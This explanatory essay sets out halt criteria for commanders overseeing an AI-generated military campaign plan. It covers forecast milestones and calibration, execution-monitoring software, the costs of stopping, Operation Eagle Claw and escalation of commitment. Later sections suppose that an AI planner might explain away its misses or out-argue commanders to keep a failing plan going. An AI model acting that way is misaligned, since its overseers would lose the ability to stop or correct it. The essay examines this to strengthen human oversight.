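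When the staff can't say how badly a failing plan would do, it can split the sceptic's dollar, betting half on a 60% hit rate and half on a 20% hit rate, and add the two results. Two opening misses still stop the plan, and catching a plan with a 60% hit rate takes about seven milestones. Splitting the bet adds roughly one milestone to the wait, a small delay that is worth accepting to protect against guessing the wrong rate.

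It is hard to get enough of these predictions early, because much of any plan is ordinary and the planner and the staff will often agree on things like fuel consumption or marching times. If they disagree only about the final week, the commander will learn who was right after he has committed everything. He could reasonably refuse an opaque plan that has no bold milestone before the first step he can't reverse.

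### Planned setbacks

A plan may include losses, like a sacrifice in chess. If milestones are treated as predictions, a loss the planner predicted counts as a hit if it occurs and a miss if it doesn't.

Suppose the planner leaves an outpost lightly held and forecasts an 85% chance that the enemy will take it by day 8, expecting the assault to draw the enemy's reserve out of position. If the outpost falls on day 8, newspapers will report a defeat, but the evidence against the plan will weaken because the planner predicted the loss. If the enemy ignores the outpost, the coalition loses nothing, but the enemy's reserve stays in place and the coalition's day 10 attack will run into it.

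Keeping the outpost should count against the plan because a later step depends on losing it, but exceeding a forecast that was only a minimum should not. The planner should say beforehand which setbacks the plan needs and which it only expects. For example, if it expects fuel deliveries to fall to 60% during the base move and they fall only to 80%, that should not count against the plan, because no later step depends on the shortfall.

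Every planned setback also needs a limit. The milestone "the outpost will fall" would be met even if everyone in the outpost died, so it should also say that the garrison will get out with, for instance, no more than five casualties. Predicting a disaster doesn't make it acceptable, so the coalition's three-day minimum for fuel still applies even if the planner gives a 95% chance that stocks will drop to one day. The commander sees the list of milestones before the operation starts and should use that review to reject any loss he isn't willing to take.

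### Stopping rules in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades, because an ethics board can't ignore the early results of a trial in which people are dying. Usually, a monitoring board examines the data at a few planned times, each with its own boundary for stopping the trial. The commonly used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are very hard to cross at first and become easier as data accumulate.

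The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in the United States in 1978, gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 people who had recently survived a heart attack. Its board planned to check the results seven times, with a stopping threshold for each check. At the second check, the difference in deaths was 2.24 standard errors in the drug's favour. Researchers without such a rule could have declared success, because a single ordinary test requires only 1.96. The threshold at that check was about 3.9, and the trial continued. At the sixth check, in October 1981, the difference was 2.82 against a threshold of about 2.2, and the trial ended nine months early. By then 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo.

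The port rule also allows repeated looks while limiting the total chance of error, but it makes early stopping easier. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries make stopping at the first look almost impossible, which suits a trial whose result has to convince other doctors. A commander gains most from stopping early, before the trucks and pumps have moved, so a rule that can halt the plan after three misses out of three suits him better. Halting a failing plan is also closer to stopping a trial for harm than for benefit, and monitoring boards commonly require less evidence to stop for harm.

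A clinical trial can draw on thousands of patients who respond more or less separately to the same drug, while a campaign happens once and its milestones depend on the same roads, weather and enemy. Statisticians also warn that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate the effect they found, and the same applies to halted plans. A plan halted after three misses out of three was probably doing better than the zero success rate this implies, and the staff should remember that when deciding what to do next.

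### How well AI systems forecast

All the limits on false stops assume that the planner's probabilities are right. A planner might assign a 90% probability to milestones that are met only 80% of the time. If a plan that meets 80% of its milestones is still worth following, the basic test will stop that plan about 23% of the time over 20 milestones, compared with 2.4% for a planner with accurate probabilities.

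The staff could allow for this by treating each 90% as 80%. A miss would then multiply the evidence against the plan by only 2, and a hit would multiply it by 0.75. Catching a plan that meets 60% of its milestones would take about 29 of them, more than the campaign has. Overconfidence therefore leads either to many false stops or to a test too slow to be useful. Bold milestones are the best protection, because a ten-point error matters much less when the staff's figure is 20%.

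*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) is the most recent test of general forecasting. It put 287 yes-or-no questions to AI systems as of 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. It measured calibration by sorting each system's forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate.

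With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated system would show a gap of about 6 points by chance if its forecasts were spread evenly across the bands. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with excellent calibration, while Claude's probably reflects a real fault. A halt criterion depends on how often events forecast at 90% came true, which neither average measures.

A system can also be well calibrated without knowing much. One that answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, and even the best system in this test had a squared error only about 31% lower than that. On 76 of the questions, the systems did worse on average than a constant 50%, with or without research. Research helped little or did harm on geopolitical questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to news coverage full of commentary and competing predictions. A campaign planner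 might do better because it would have reports from its own side's trucks and drones, but it would also face an enemy trying to mislead it.

AI systems look better when compared with people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark's market questions cover topics such as World Cup goals and the warmest July, but leave out the novel geopolitical situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but questions about a campaign are much more like its clients'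 questions than like questions about World Cup goals.

Little of this evidence concerns war. ForecastBench draws some questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, but the institute's announcement gives no separate score for them, and its ranking measures accuracy rather than calibration. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tests models on a conflict that began after their training ended. It examines whether they reason coherently as the conflict unfolds, not whether their 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten.

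Forecasters can fail badly on the tests that do cover fighting. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested how well models predicted whether conflicts in particular countries would escalate. Without any evidence beyond its training, Llama-3.3-70B forecast escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little news coverage, and it was right in 53. GPT-4o missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia. Because the errors went in opposite directions in different countries, no single correction would have fixed them. Both models are old, and current ones may well do better.

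*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) uses questions closer in form to milestones. Given 60 days of data on a conflict, a system must predict whether deaths in the next 14 days will exceed 130% of the recent two-week level. The 310 test cases come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and 21% of them escalated. A system that always answered "no" would therefore be right 79% of the time, so a planner's hit rate can be misleading on its own.

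In all these tests, the systems forecast events that others caused. No published test has scored an AI planner's probability forecasts for the results of its own campaign. The statistical tools to do this exist. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses the same betting method to check weather forecasts as they arrive.

A headquarters could start building the planner's track record now by having it write milestones for every exercise. A hundred milestones that the planner gave a 90% chance would be enough to estimate how often such milestones are met to within about six points, which is enough to tell 90% from 80%. Weather forecasters get that many results in a few months. A headquarters that runs four exercises a year, with 20 such milestones in each, would need 15 months, provided it kept the same planner.

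## Software that compares a plan with events

A headquarters that scored an AI planner's forecasts would be using an old technique that researchers call execution monitoring. A program stores what should be true after each step of a plan, compares this with observations, and responds to any difference. Military laboratories were building such programs by the 1990s. These programs show that software can compare a plan with events, but they usually respond to a mismatch by replanning, and they rely on a model of the world that people wrote and can read.

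### A robot's table of conditions

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, a program that ran plans for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. For each step of a plan, a table listed the facts that had to be true for that step and all the later ones to work. Before every move, PLANEX found the latest step whose facts were all true and carried it out.

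Suppose the port coalition's plan has three steps: prepare the new supply base, move the pumps there, and run convoys from it. The last step needs pumps at the new base and an open road. If an ally has already installed pumps there, the program skips the second step. If a pump falls off its truck, the program repeats that step. If the road closes, the program can't complete the plan from any step, because none of them reopens a road, so it has to request a new plan.

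The table also shows which changes to ignore. Rain at the old base doesn't matter once the pumps have left, because no remaining step depends on the weather there. A staff with an opaque plan would want this list, but PLANEX could use one only because people had written down what each of the robot's actions required and changed.

*Details of the CFOR Planner* (Gratch, 2002) gives such a description for military units. A "move" requires the group to be at its starting point, and afterwards the group is at its destination and no longer at the start. The planner keeps a description of the world as it currently appears, and it ends a task when the expected effects appear there. If a failure detector written for that task is triggered, the task first enters a "failing" state, in which the planner can send an order to abort and put things in a coherent state. The planner then assumes that any effect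 it hasn't yet seen will never occur. To repair the plan, it uses a record of how decisions depended on each other and withdraws those that contributed to the problem.

The orderly abort resembles a stand-down, but it ends only one task, and the planner continues with the rest. Gratch's expected effects are much looser than milestones because they have no dates and need only appear at some point while the task is running. A late convoy therefore counts as a failure only if someone has written a detector for lateness. The effects also have no probabilities, because Gratch chose not to model failure explicitly, partly to avoid the extra complexity.

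### Goal-driven autonomy

Later researchers let the program change its goal as well as its plan. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes a method called goal-driven autonomy, in which the planner produces a list of actions and an expectation for each, meaning the states the program might find itself in afterwards. The program then works through a cycle:

1. It compares what it observes with the expectation and looks for a discrepancy.
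2. It generates an explanation of the discrepancy.
3. It formulates a new goal in response.
4. It decides which of its goals to pursue next.

At the port, the discrepancy might be that convoys take 13 hours when the planner expected 10. The program might tentatively attribute the delay to mines closing one lane, add the goal of clearing the road, and rank it above delivering fuel.

In a fuller version of the method, the program can respond to a discrepancy by continuing, repairing the plan, deferring the goal or dropping it. Dropping a goal is the closest these systems come to a halt, but the program makes that choice itself. Aha has a good reason for this, because his group applied the method to underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact for weeks. He writes that an operator who was always available could simply control the machine. The port commander is available, so he can use the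 software to generate expectations and detect discrepancies, and have people make the decisions about goals.

The commander should be wary of the program's explanations for surprises. In one extension that Aha describes, the program may respond to a surprise by revising what it assumed about the initial situation or about how other agents behave. Any good forecaster learns this way, but if the program can explain every miss, there will always be a reason to continue the plan. The staff should score each miss before reading the explanation.

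### Monitors for an air campaign

In the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a larger system for the officer who commands a joint force's air operations. *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (Myers, 2000) describes the prototype, which SRI International built on several of its older planning programs. The prototype planned campaigns to win control of the air over a region. Its plans could contain several thousand elements, and it produced a plan in under a minute.

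The system added rules called monitors to each plan, each linking an event to a response. A failure monitor might call for changes if a set of critical targets survived. A knowledge monitor checked whether information needed for a decision had arrived, such as a weather report that would affect the choice of aircraft. An assumption monitor, like a signpost, watched for changes that undermined the plan before any mission had failed.

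The software derived the assumption monitors automatically. It went back through the steps it had taken to build the plan and collected the conditions each one required. It then removed conditions that couldn't change, such as geography, and those that earlier actions in the plan would bring about. If it had planned the port's base move, it might have collected the conditions that the new site is on flat ground, the pumps are there, and the road is open. The ground won't change and the plan delivers the pumps, so only the road would need a monitor.

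A violated assumption led to an alert, a plan repair or a standard procedure. For missions, the system could wait until failures passed a threshold, because Myers considered the failure of a single action neither necessary nor sufficient for changing a plan. Myers also allowed for "unattributable" failures, in which every action has succeeded and every assumption holds, but somebody judges that the plan isn't working. Such failures resemble missing milestones when no signpost has appeared. A human had to detect them, though the designers hoped that other software would eventually make this judgment.

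Monitoring a campaign is harder than monitoring a robot, because pilots and other people carry out the actions and the software depends on their reports, which may arrive late or not at all. The prototype processed actions in order, so it had to assign each one an outcome, which could be "unknown", before considering the next. Myers thought a better version would handle reports in whatever order they arrived.

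SRI demonstrated the system against a simulator in which users could set the rates of failure and delay. In one demonstration, a report of a downed pilot triggered a rescue mission. Later, a report of possible new anti-aircraft missiles led the commander to add attacks on the facilities supporting them, and too many failed missions against missile sites triggered another repair of the plan. These runs showed that the parts worked together, but not that a commander would have fought better with them. DARPA ended the initial programme in December 1998, more than a year before the contract was due to finish, and Myers still listed evaluation as an open challenge.

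### Simulating forward from the present

*Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation* (Hill, 2001) describes the Anticipatory Planning Support System, which was designed to detect problems before they occurred. Hill (not the Hill of *Alien Oracles*) built it as a doctoral project while serving as a US Army officer. The idea came from Huba Wass de Czege, a retired general who wanted planning and execution to be one continuous process.

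Hill's plan is a tree. Each node holds a planned state, which records where every unit should be and how strong it should be at a given time. Each branch is a set of actions leading from one node to the next. To check a node, a monitor simulates forward from the actual state to the node's time and compares the resulting "anticipated state" with the planned one. The weighted differences in position and strength give an estimate of how likely the force is to reach that node.

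The port's fuel shows why this helps. The planner expects deliveries during the move to cover 60% of what the forward units burn, so their stock should fall from 5 days of fuel at dawn on day 3 to 4.2 at dawn on day 5. If deliveries cover only 50%, the stock on day 5 will be 4.0, only 0.2 below plan. Simulating forward at the same rate puts the stock at 3.0 at dawn on day 7, which is the coalition's minimum, instead of the planned 3.4. If the recovery then comes a day late, the stock will fall to 2.5.

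When a node needed more options, Hill's system assigned it a planning program, which generated new branches by combining and altering earlier ones and keeping the most promising. The system prioritized nodes that were likely, close in time and had few branches. It could also propose removing branches that events had made impossible.

Hill tested the system in three scenarios, ranging from one unit to two battalions on each side. Each scenario had three versions, in which the battle followed a path already in the plan, left a path and came back to it, or left the plan altogether. A separate simulation supplied the "actual" events. In the largest battle that left the plan, four of the five planning programs were still working on the original paths about 5 minutes into the operation. By 9 minutes, four had switched to planning from the actual state, and by 14 minutes all five had.

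When events diverged from every path the planner had predicted, the system responded by doing more planning with the same planner. Hill calls this "exactly the desired behavior", but it would be wrong for a halt criterion. He wanted to keep options open for a commander who understood the battle, so he had no reason to treat the divergence as evidence against the planner. The tests also measured where the planning effort went, not the quality of the new plans.

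Another weakness of simulating forward is that it uses the planner's own model. If the model predicts that the convoys will recover on day 7, the anticipated state will show that recovery, however slow the real road is. The staff also needs to compare what the planner forecast for today with what happened, which requires no simulation.

### Deep Green

Hill's thesis also describes OpSim, an earlier monitoring system by Surdu, Haines and Pooch that alerted the decision maker when a plan was at risk of failing. John Surdu later managed Deep Green, a DARPA programme that began in 2008 and tried to do something similar for a brigade commander.

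The commander would sketch an option while describing it aloud, and software would turn the sketch into a plan. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would combine both sides' options to generate many possible futures. Another component, Crystal Ball, would use reports from the real operation to update the likelihood of each future and warn the commander of approaching decision points. It would also identify the futures that most needed further planning, so a surprise would again lead to more options.

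DARPA closed Deep Green before the complete system became a working tool for headquarters. The published designs date from the programme's early years, so they contain no explanation for the closure. The closure is weak evidence about the idea, because research programmes can stop for lack of money or a sponsor, not only because of bad results. Deep Green still came closer than most systems to putting decision points into software, because it tied its warnings to choices the commander would have to make.

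### What recent generators hand over

Recent research on courses of action has concentrated on producing plans quickly. Three published designs use very different methods, but none gives the commander a dated list of events to expect.

| System | What it gives the commander | Expected observations | Branches or decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT (2024) | A name, an overview and one command for each unit; results from a simulation after approval | None in the plan | None |
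| Swedish battalion method (2025) | Starting positions, a score, groups of similar options | A simulated sequence of battles, not framed as forecasts | None to prepare in advance |
| South Korean architecture (2026) | A recommended option with its chance of success, expected damage and reliability | None specified for execution | None specified |

The US Army took a system called COA-GPT to an exercise in California in July 2026. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested an early version, based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The system had to get a force across a river and seize an objective. It had to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, but its template had no place for what should happen next. Each unit received one command at the start and followed it to the end.

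On average, the text-only version scored higher than earlier AI methods. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert. But its forces suffered more casualties than those of the other methods, and Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because the others could issue new commands throughout the battle. The result gives some idea of the harm done when a plan doesn't respond to events.

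The system also came close to producing forecasts. Goecks and Waytowich simulated each plan ten times and recorded the losses on both sides. If a force lost no more than five units in nine of the ten runs, a staff could write that down as a milestone with a 90% probability. That figure would greatly overstate the certainty, because the game is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan vary little, and the enemy mainly holds fixed positions. Losses against a real enemy would vary much more.

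*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, addresses the narrower problem of where to place up to 16 platoons among 14 areas on a peninsula as an enemy battalion advances. Sixteen platoons can be placed in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. With ten platoons, the method finds good placements after simulating about 4,500, which takes seven to eight minutes. A placement's score depends mostly on how much enemy strength breaks through, with smaller weights for losses on each side.

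The method calculates much of the information required for a halt criterion. In the best plan for seven platoons, the simulation shows a delaying battle in area 8 and a decisive one in area 12, with the strength of both sides at each stage. An officer could turn this into a forecast that the enemy should leave area 8 by a certain time with no more than a certain strength. The simulation also explores branches. When the defenders win a battle, it tries many ways of redeploying the survivors and keeps the one with the best result. The commander sees the outcome of that choice, but not prepared alternatives with the conditions for using each.

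The forecasts would share the method's simplifications. Losses come from US Army tables, the enemy follows fixed routes whatever happens, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather in combat. A staff might therefore set wide limits, but it could at least read the tables and decide which numbers to distrust. Schubert and colleagues do allow for changing events by generating new options as the battle proceeds, and they list reusing partial results in replanning as an open question.

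The third design is only a proposal. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) follow the usual steps of military planning and suggest AI techniques for each. They want the software to show in which phases an option gains or loses its advantage, which would be a useful start on a list of milestones. But their detailed design covers only planning, and they leave automating execution and validating the whole system to future work.

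Their design includes a map of the enemy that would make a good early test of a planner. Solid lines mark units that someone has observed, and dashed lines mark units whose positions the AI has estimated from doctrine and terrain. A scout or a drone can check each estimate. If the planner predicts that eight of ten dashed units will be where it drew them, and scouts find only three there, the commander has evidence before the first battle that the planner's model of the enemy is less accurate than predicted.

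### When nobody wrote the model

Park and colleagues also want to replace today's rule-based combat simulations with AI models trained on past battles and on plans that experts consider good. In the older systems, people entered how fast a unit moves, what an attack needs and how losses grow, so when a monitor went off, a person could read which condition had been broken. A neural network spreads that knowledge over a very large number of learned values, so it has no written condition, such as "this plan needs the road to stay open", for a person to read.

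A neural-network planner can still state expectations, and the staff can still compare them with events, but it doesn't list the facts that the remaining steps depend on. Suppose it forecasts 200 facts about day 4 and gets each one right 95% of the time. About ten will be wrong even if the plan is going well. PLANEX could have picked out the ones that mattered, because its table contained only facts that the remaining steps needed. Myers's software could have traced each one to the part of the plan that relied on it. With a neural network, the staff would see about ten differences and have no list showing which ones affect the rest of the plan.

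The staff could recover some of this by rerunning the planner, as it did before the operation, but correcting one forecast fact in each test. If the remaining orders don't change, that difference probably doesn't affect the planner's output. Testing all ten differences would be practical only with a fast planner.

A neural planner may not form expectations that people could check against events. DeepMind's MuZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, the value of a position and promising moves. Its designers didn't require the model's internal states to correspond to anything on the board. A campaign planner built the same way could be very good at choosing orders but have no forecasts of fuel or convoy times to report. The coalition would have to ask for those forecasts when it bought the planner, rather than when the plan arrived.

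Replanning also becomes harder to trust. When events diverge from a plan, either something unlucky has happened or the model is wrong. Planning again from the actual situation deals with bad luck, but it doesn't deal with a wrong model unless the planner also corrects the model. Suppose the port planner's model assumes that a round trip on the new road takes 10 hours when it really takes 13. Every evening the planner receives the trucks' true positions, plans again from them, and forecasts two trips per truck for the next day. Every forecast is wrong for the same reason. An officer could find the 10 and change it in a model that people wrote, but if the model is a neural network, the best evidence of the fault is the series of wrong forecasts, which is lost if new plans erase the old forecasts.

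### Language-model agents that predict first

Some recent language-model agents predict the results of their actions. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2025), Chae and colleagues trained a model to describe in words how a web page would change after each action an agent was considering. The agent, which carried out tasks on websites, then chose the action with the most promising description. The method is encouraging because the predictions are in plain language and come before the action. But the agent uses them to choose what to do, and the method doesn't stop the agent when a prediction turns out to be wrong. A web page also responds within seconds, so it is much easier to predict than an enemy over several weeks.

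A campaign planner could use the same format, with a milestone for each important order and a list of the later orders that depend on it. An ordinary database, without AI, could compare these entries with the transport unit's log and alert the staff when events met a halt criterion. It would be safer to keep this database separate from the planner, so that a fault in the planner's model couldn't also affect the record of its misses.

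## What stopping an operation costs and whether commanders do it

An alert that events have met a halt criterion is useful only if the coalition can stop without serious harm and someone gives the order. Stopping does little harm on some days of a campaign and is disastrous on others. It is also doubtful that anyone would give the order, because people who have a clear rule for stopping often carry on.

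### Four responses

"Halting" can mean four things. In a review, the staff re-examines the plan while the operation continues. In a hold, units finish what they have begun, but the commander issues no further irreversible orders. In an operational pause, the force stops some activities but expects to resume them. In a stand-down, the force ends the plan and moves to a safer posture prepared in advance.

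Suppose the port convoys turn out to be slow on day 4. In a review, transport officers would investigate the delay while the trucks kept running. In a hold, the trucks would also keep running, but the last pumps would stay at the old base. In a pause, the forward units would stop advancing for two days to build up fuel. In a stand-down, they would fall back to the line they can defend.

The hold is probably the most useful response to an opaque plan, because it sacrifices little and leaves the other three responses available. When the evidence against the plan reaches 5, the level suggested earlier for a review, a commander who began 90% sure of the plan should put the chance of failure at about 36%. That is usually too low to justify abandoning a campaign, but high enough to justify waiting a day before removing the last pumps.

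A one-day hold on those pumps still delays the recovery by a day if the new base can't open on day 7 without them. The staff should therefore ask the planner beforehand how long each irreversible order can wait.

### Culmination, pauses and termination

NATO defines an operational pause as a temporary stop to certain activities to keep a force from reaching culmination, the point at which it can no longer continue the operation under current conditions. An attacker who reaches that point must go over to the defence or risk a counter-attack and defeat. A defender who reaches it needs reinforcements, or must break contact or withdraw.

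A commander who wants to stop by choice must do so before then. At the port, the forward units need two days' fuel to fall back, and the staff allows half a day to report and half a day to decide. So the coalition's three-day minimum would be just enough if deliveries stopped completely. A halt criterion set at two and a half days of fuel would come too late for an orderly withdrawal.

NATO wants planners to keep pauses to a minimum, and warns that the enemy can also use one to rest, reinforce and resupply. Equal reinforcement favours the weaker side. If 6,000 coalition troops face 3,000 defenders, and each side gains 1,000 during a three-day pause, the coalition's advantage falls from 2:1 to 1.75:1, and the pause uses up a tenth of its 30 days.

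The pause in the doctrine is meant to rest a tired force, which does some good whatever else happens. A commander who pauses because he doubts the plan gains only what he learns in the meantime, so he should be able to name an observation that is due during the pause and would change his mind. If he can't, he will face the same decision three days later against a stronger enemy.

Ending the operation altogether is partly a political matter. In NATO's system, political leaders define the termination criteria, which are the conditions for ending an operation. Commanders keep checking whether these conditions are still valid and attainable, and the strategic commander uses their assessments in periodic reviews of the mission. Termination criteria mainly describe an acceptable end to the conflict, while a halt criterion describes a failing plan. The coalition might abandon the AI's plan on day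 9 and still want the port, but a stand-down could easily make the 30-day deadline impossible to meet. The people who set the deadline should therefore approve the halt criteria before the operation starts.

### How the cost changes by day

At dawn on day 5, the port's supply base is half moved and the forward units have 4.2 days of fuel left. The commander now has three options:

- If he finishes the move and the planner is right, deliveries recover at dawn on day 7, when stocks stand at 3.4 days.
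- If he orders deliveries from the old base, they resume a day and a half later, when stocks stand at 3.6 days.
- If he freezes everything, with some pumps at each site, deliveries stay at 60% of consumption. Stocks reach the three-day minimum at dawn on day 8 and go on falling.

Freezing the move is the worst of these options. It is worse even than never starting, which would have left the units with five days of fuel. It is still tempting because "stop where you are" sounds cautious. The staff should mark the points where the force can safely stand still, and specify in the criteria whether a force halted between two of them should go on to the next or return to the last.

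More generally, the commander can add the cost of stopping now, S, to the earlier comparison of the gain from success, G, with the further loss from failure, L. Continuing is better on average if the chance of success, p, satisfies

pG − (1 − p)L > −S, which means p > (L − S)/(G + L).

The table uses invented costs for the port, with G and L both set at 100.

| Day | State of the plan | What stopping involves | Cost of stopping | Chance of success needed to continue |
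|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing has moved | Cancelling the trucks | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | The base is half moved | Going back to the old base | 30 | 35% |
| 8 | The new base works | Staying put and replanning | 10 | 45% |
| 12 | Troops are fighting near the harbour | Withdrawing under fire | 60 | 20% |
| 25 | The channel is clear | Giving up a port that is nearly open | 90 | 5% |

The harm from stopping doesn't rise steadily. Stopping on day 8 is less harmful than stopping on day 5, because the force has a working base again. By day 12, a commander could be right to continue a plan that he thinks will probably fail. He would look stubborn to an outsider, and a commander who really was stubborn could give the same explanation. Agreeing before day 1 on how much harm stopping would do would help, because nobody has a decision to defend yet.

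Only future costs belong in the calculation. Fuel that the trucks burned on day 3 is gone whatever the commander does next.

### Operation Eagle Claw

In April 1980, US commanders called off an attempt to rescue the Americans held hostage at the US embassy in Tehran, following a halt criterion they had set beforehand. Most of the details come from the official review, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), written by six senior officers who had taken no part in the operation.

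Eight helicopters were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a site in the Iranian desert. There they would refuel from C-130 transport aircraft, pick up the rescue force and go on to a hideout. In January the planners had set minimums of seven helicopters at launch, six at Desert One and five at the hideout. The Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* confirms that the plan included the minimum of six.

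About two hours into the flight, a cockpit warning indicated that a rotor blade on one helicopter might be about to fail. The crew landed, confirmed the warning and abandoned the aircraft, as normal procedure required. The formation then flew into unforecast clouds of suspended dust, where the pilot of a second helicopter lost several essential instruments and turned back. Six helicopters reached Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late, but one of them had a hydraulic failure that the crew could not repair in time.

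Five of the eight helicopters were left. The commander at Desert One radioed this to the task force commander, who told Washington that he meant to abort, and President Carter agreed. The decision was arguable because five was the number the January figures required at the hideout. The mission could have continued if nothing else broke, but three helicopters had already dropped out that night.

Eight men died during the withdrawal when a helicopter, moving so that another could take on more fuel for the flight home, hit a C-130. Both aircraft caught fire, and five other men were injured. The survivors left in the remaining C-130s and abandoned the other helicopters, some with classified material aboard.

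The crews had instructions to fly the helicopters back to Nimitz if the mission was aborted at Desert One, but they had never rehearsed at full scale. To preserve secrecy, the last exercise used only two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, the noise of 28 engines made it hard to talk, people were barely recognisable in the dark, and some pilots didn't know who was giving them orders. The review group thought clearer command arrangements would have reduced the confusion but would not have changed the outcome.

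The eight deaths show that a stand-down is an operation in its own right, with its own fuel, movements and dangers. They don't prove that aborting was a mistake, since the review group noted that even with six working helicopters, the late start might have led to something worse. The stand-down at the port would be prepared only after the trucks and troops had practised falling back in the dark and with their full numbers.

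Stopping also did more harm as the night went on. If the task force had turned back when it met the dust, it might have been able to try again later. By the time it aborted at Desert One, it had stopped a bus with 44 Iranians aboard and set a fuel truck on fire. The review group concluded that discovery was certain if the force withdrew. The planners had set a firm minimum for helicopters but none for visibility. A visibility minimum might have stopped the mission sooner and with less harm.

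More spare helicopters would have made a halt less likely. If each had an independent 80% chance of arriving fit to continue, eight would meet the minimum of six about 80% of the time, and ten would do so about 97% of the time. The review group thought that planners free of other constraints would have wanted at least ten. (The dust affected every helicopter at once, so the real benefit would have been smaller.)

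### A landing rule that pilots rarely follow

Eagle Claw is one case, and airline pilots face a similar choice every day. An approach is "stable" if, by a set height above the runway, the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed and ready to land. If the approach isn't stable, airlines require the pilot to climb away and try again (a "go-around").

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those lead to a go-around. Out of 1,000 approaches, about 40 are unstable, and in about 39 of those the pilot continues towards the runway in breach of the rule.

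The foundation had asked a consultancy, The Presage Group, to find out why compliance is so poor. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, by three of the project's researchers (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013), treats this as a psychological problem. One likely cause is that crews come to see the rule as too strict, because accidents are rare and nearly all of those 39 flights land safely. A headquarters could come to see a halt criterion the same way after ignoring it in exercises and winning anyway.

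The go-around rule may be too strict, but the Flight Safety Foundation doesn't treat breaches of it as harmless. Its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* calls failure to go around the biggest risk factor in approach and landing accidents. It also warns that a go-around has its own risks, which airlines should understand before encouraging more of them. Operation Eagle Claw supports the same caution about military stand-downs.

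Breaking off is in some ways easier for pilots than for the port commander. They practise the manoeuvre, it usually takes only a few minutes and some fuel, and they can land at the second attempt. A commander who stands down may lose the campaign, and he has probably never stood down before. But he usually has hours to decide, rather than a pilot's seconds, and a staff to remind him of the rule.

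The rule at Desert One was also unusually easy to apply, because anybody could count the helicopters and everyone understood that five might not carry the force. The port staff can make its criteria just as easy to count, but not as easy to understand, because nobody knows why the planner's milestones matter to the plan. Commanders may be less willing to give up a campaign over a number if they don't understand why it matters.

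### Commitment to a failing choice

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Barry Staw ran the best-known experiment in 1976, with 240 business students. Some of them chose which of two company divisions should receive research money, then learned that their choice had done badly. When asked to divide another $20 million between the divisions, they gave an average of about $13 million to the one they had picked. Other students received the same bad news about somebody else's choice, and they gave that division an average of about $9 million.

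Both groups knew the same facts about the company, so the gap of about $4 million came from having made the first choice. These were students with imaginary money, so the result may not apply directly to generals with real troops. A general has much more to lose by admitting a mistake, but a commander who adopted an AI's plan might find it easier to drop because he can blame the software. We don't know which effect is stronger.

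The U.S. Army War College has some evidence from officers. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team in a July 2025 wargame about the Pacific that used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it, and when they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits.

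Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan was flawed. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost the game. The officers had already found the fault, so they needed a rule about what to do next rather than better milestones.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it concerns one team and a model that is now old. A team might cling just as hard to a bad first plan if a respected colonel had written it. In another exercise that month, students preparing a response to a Chinese cyber-attack settled on a much less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended. Officers can therefore depart from an AI's advice, at least when no operation is under way.

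### When the planner argues for continuing

Donovan didn't have to defend its plan, but a future AI planner might, because after several misses a commander would naturally ask it whether to continue. It will be able to draw on more detail about the plan than anyone else in the headquarters, and its arguments may also be more persuasive than anyone else's.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a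 chat on a neutral topic, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

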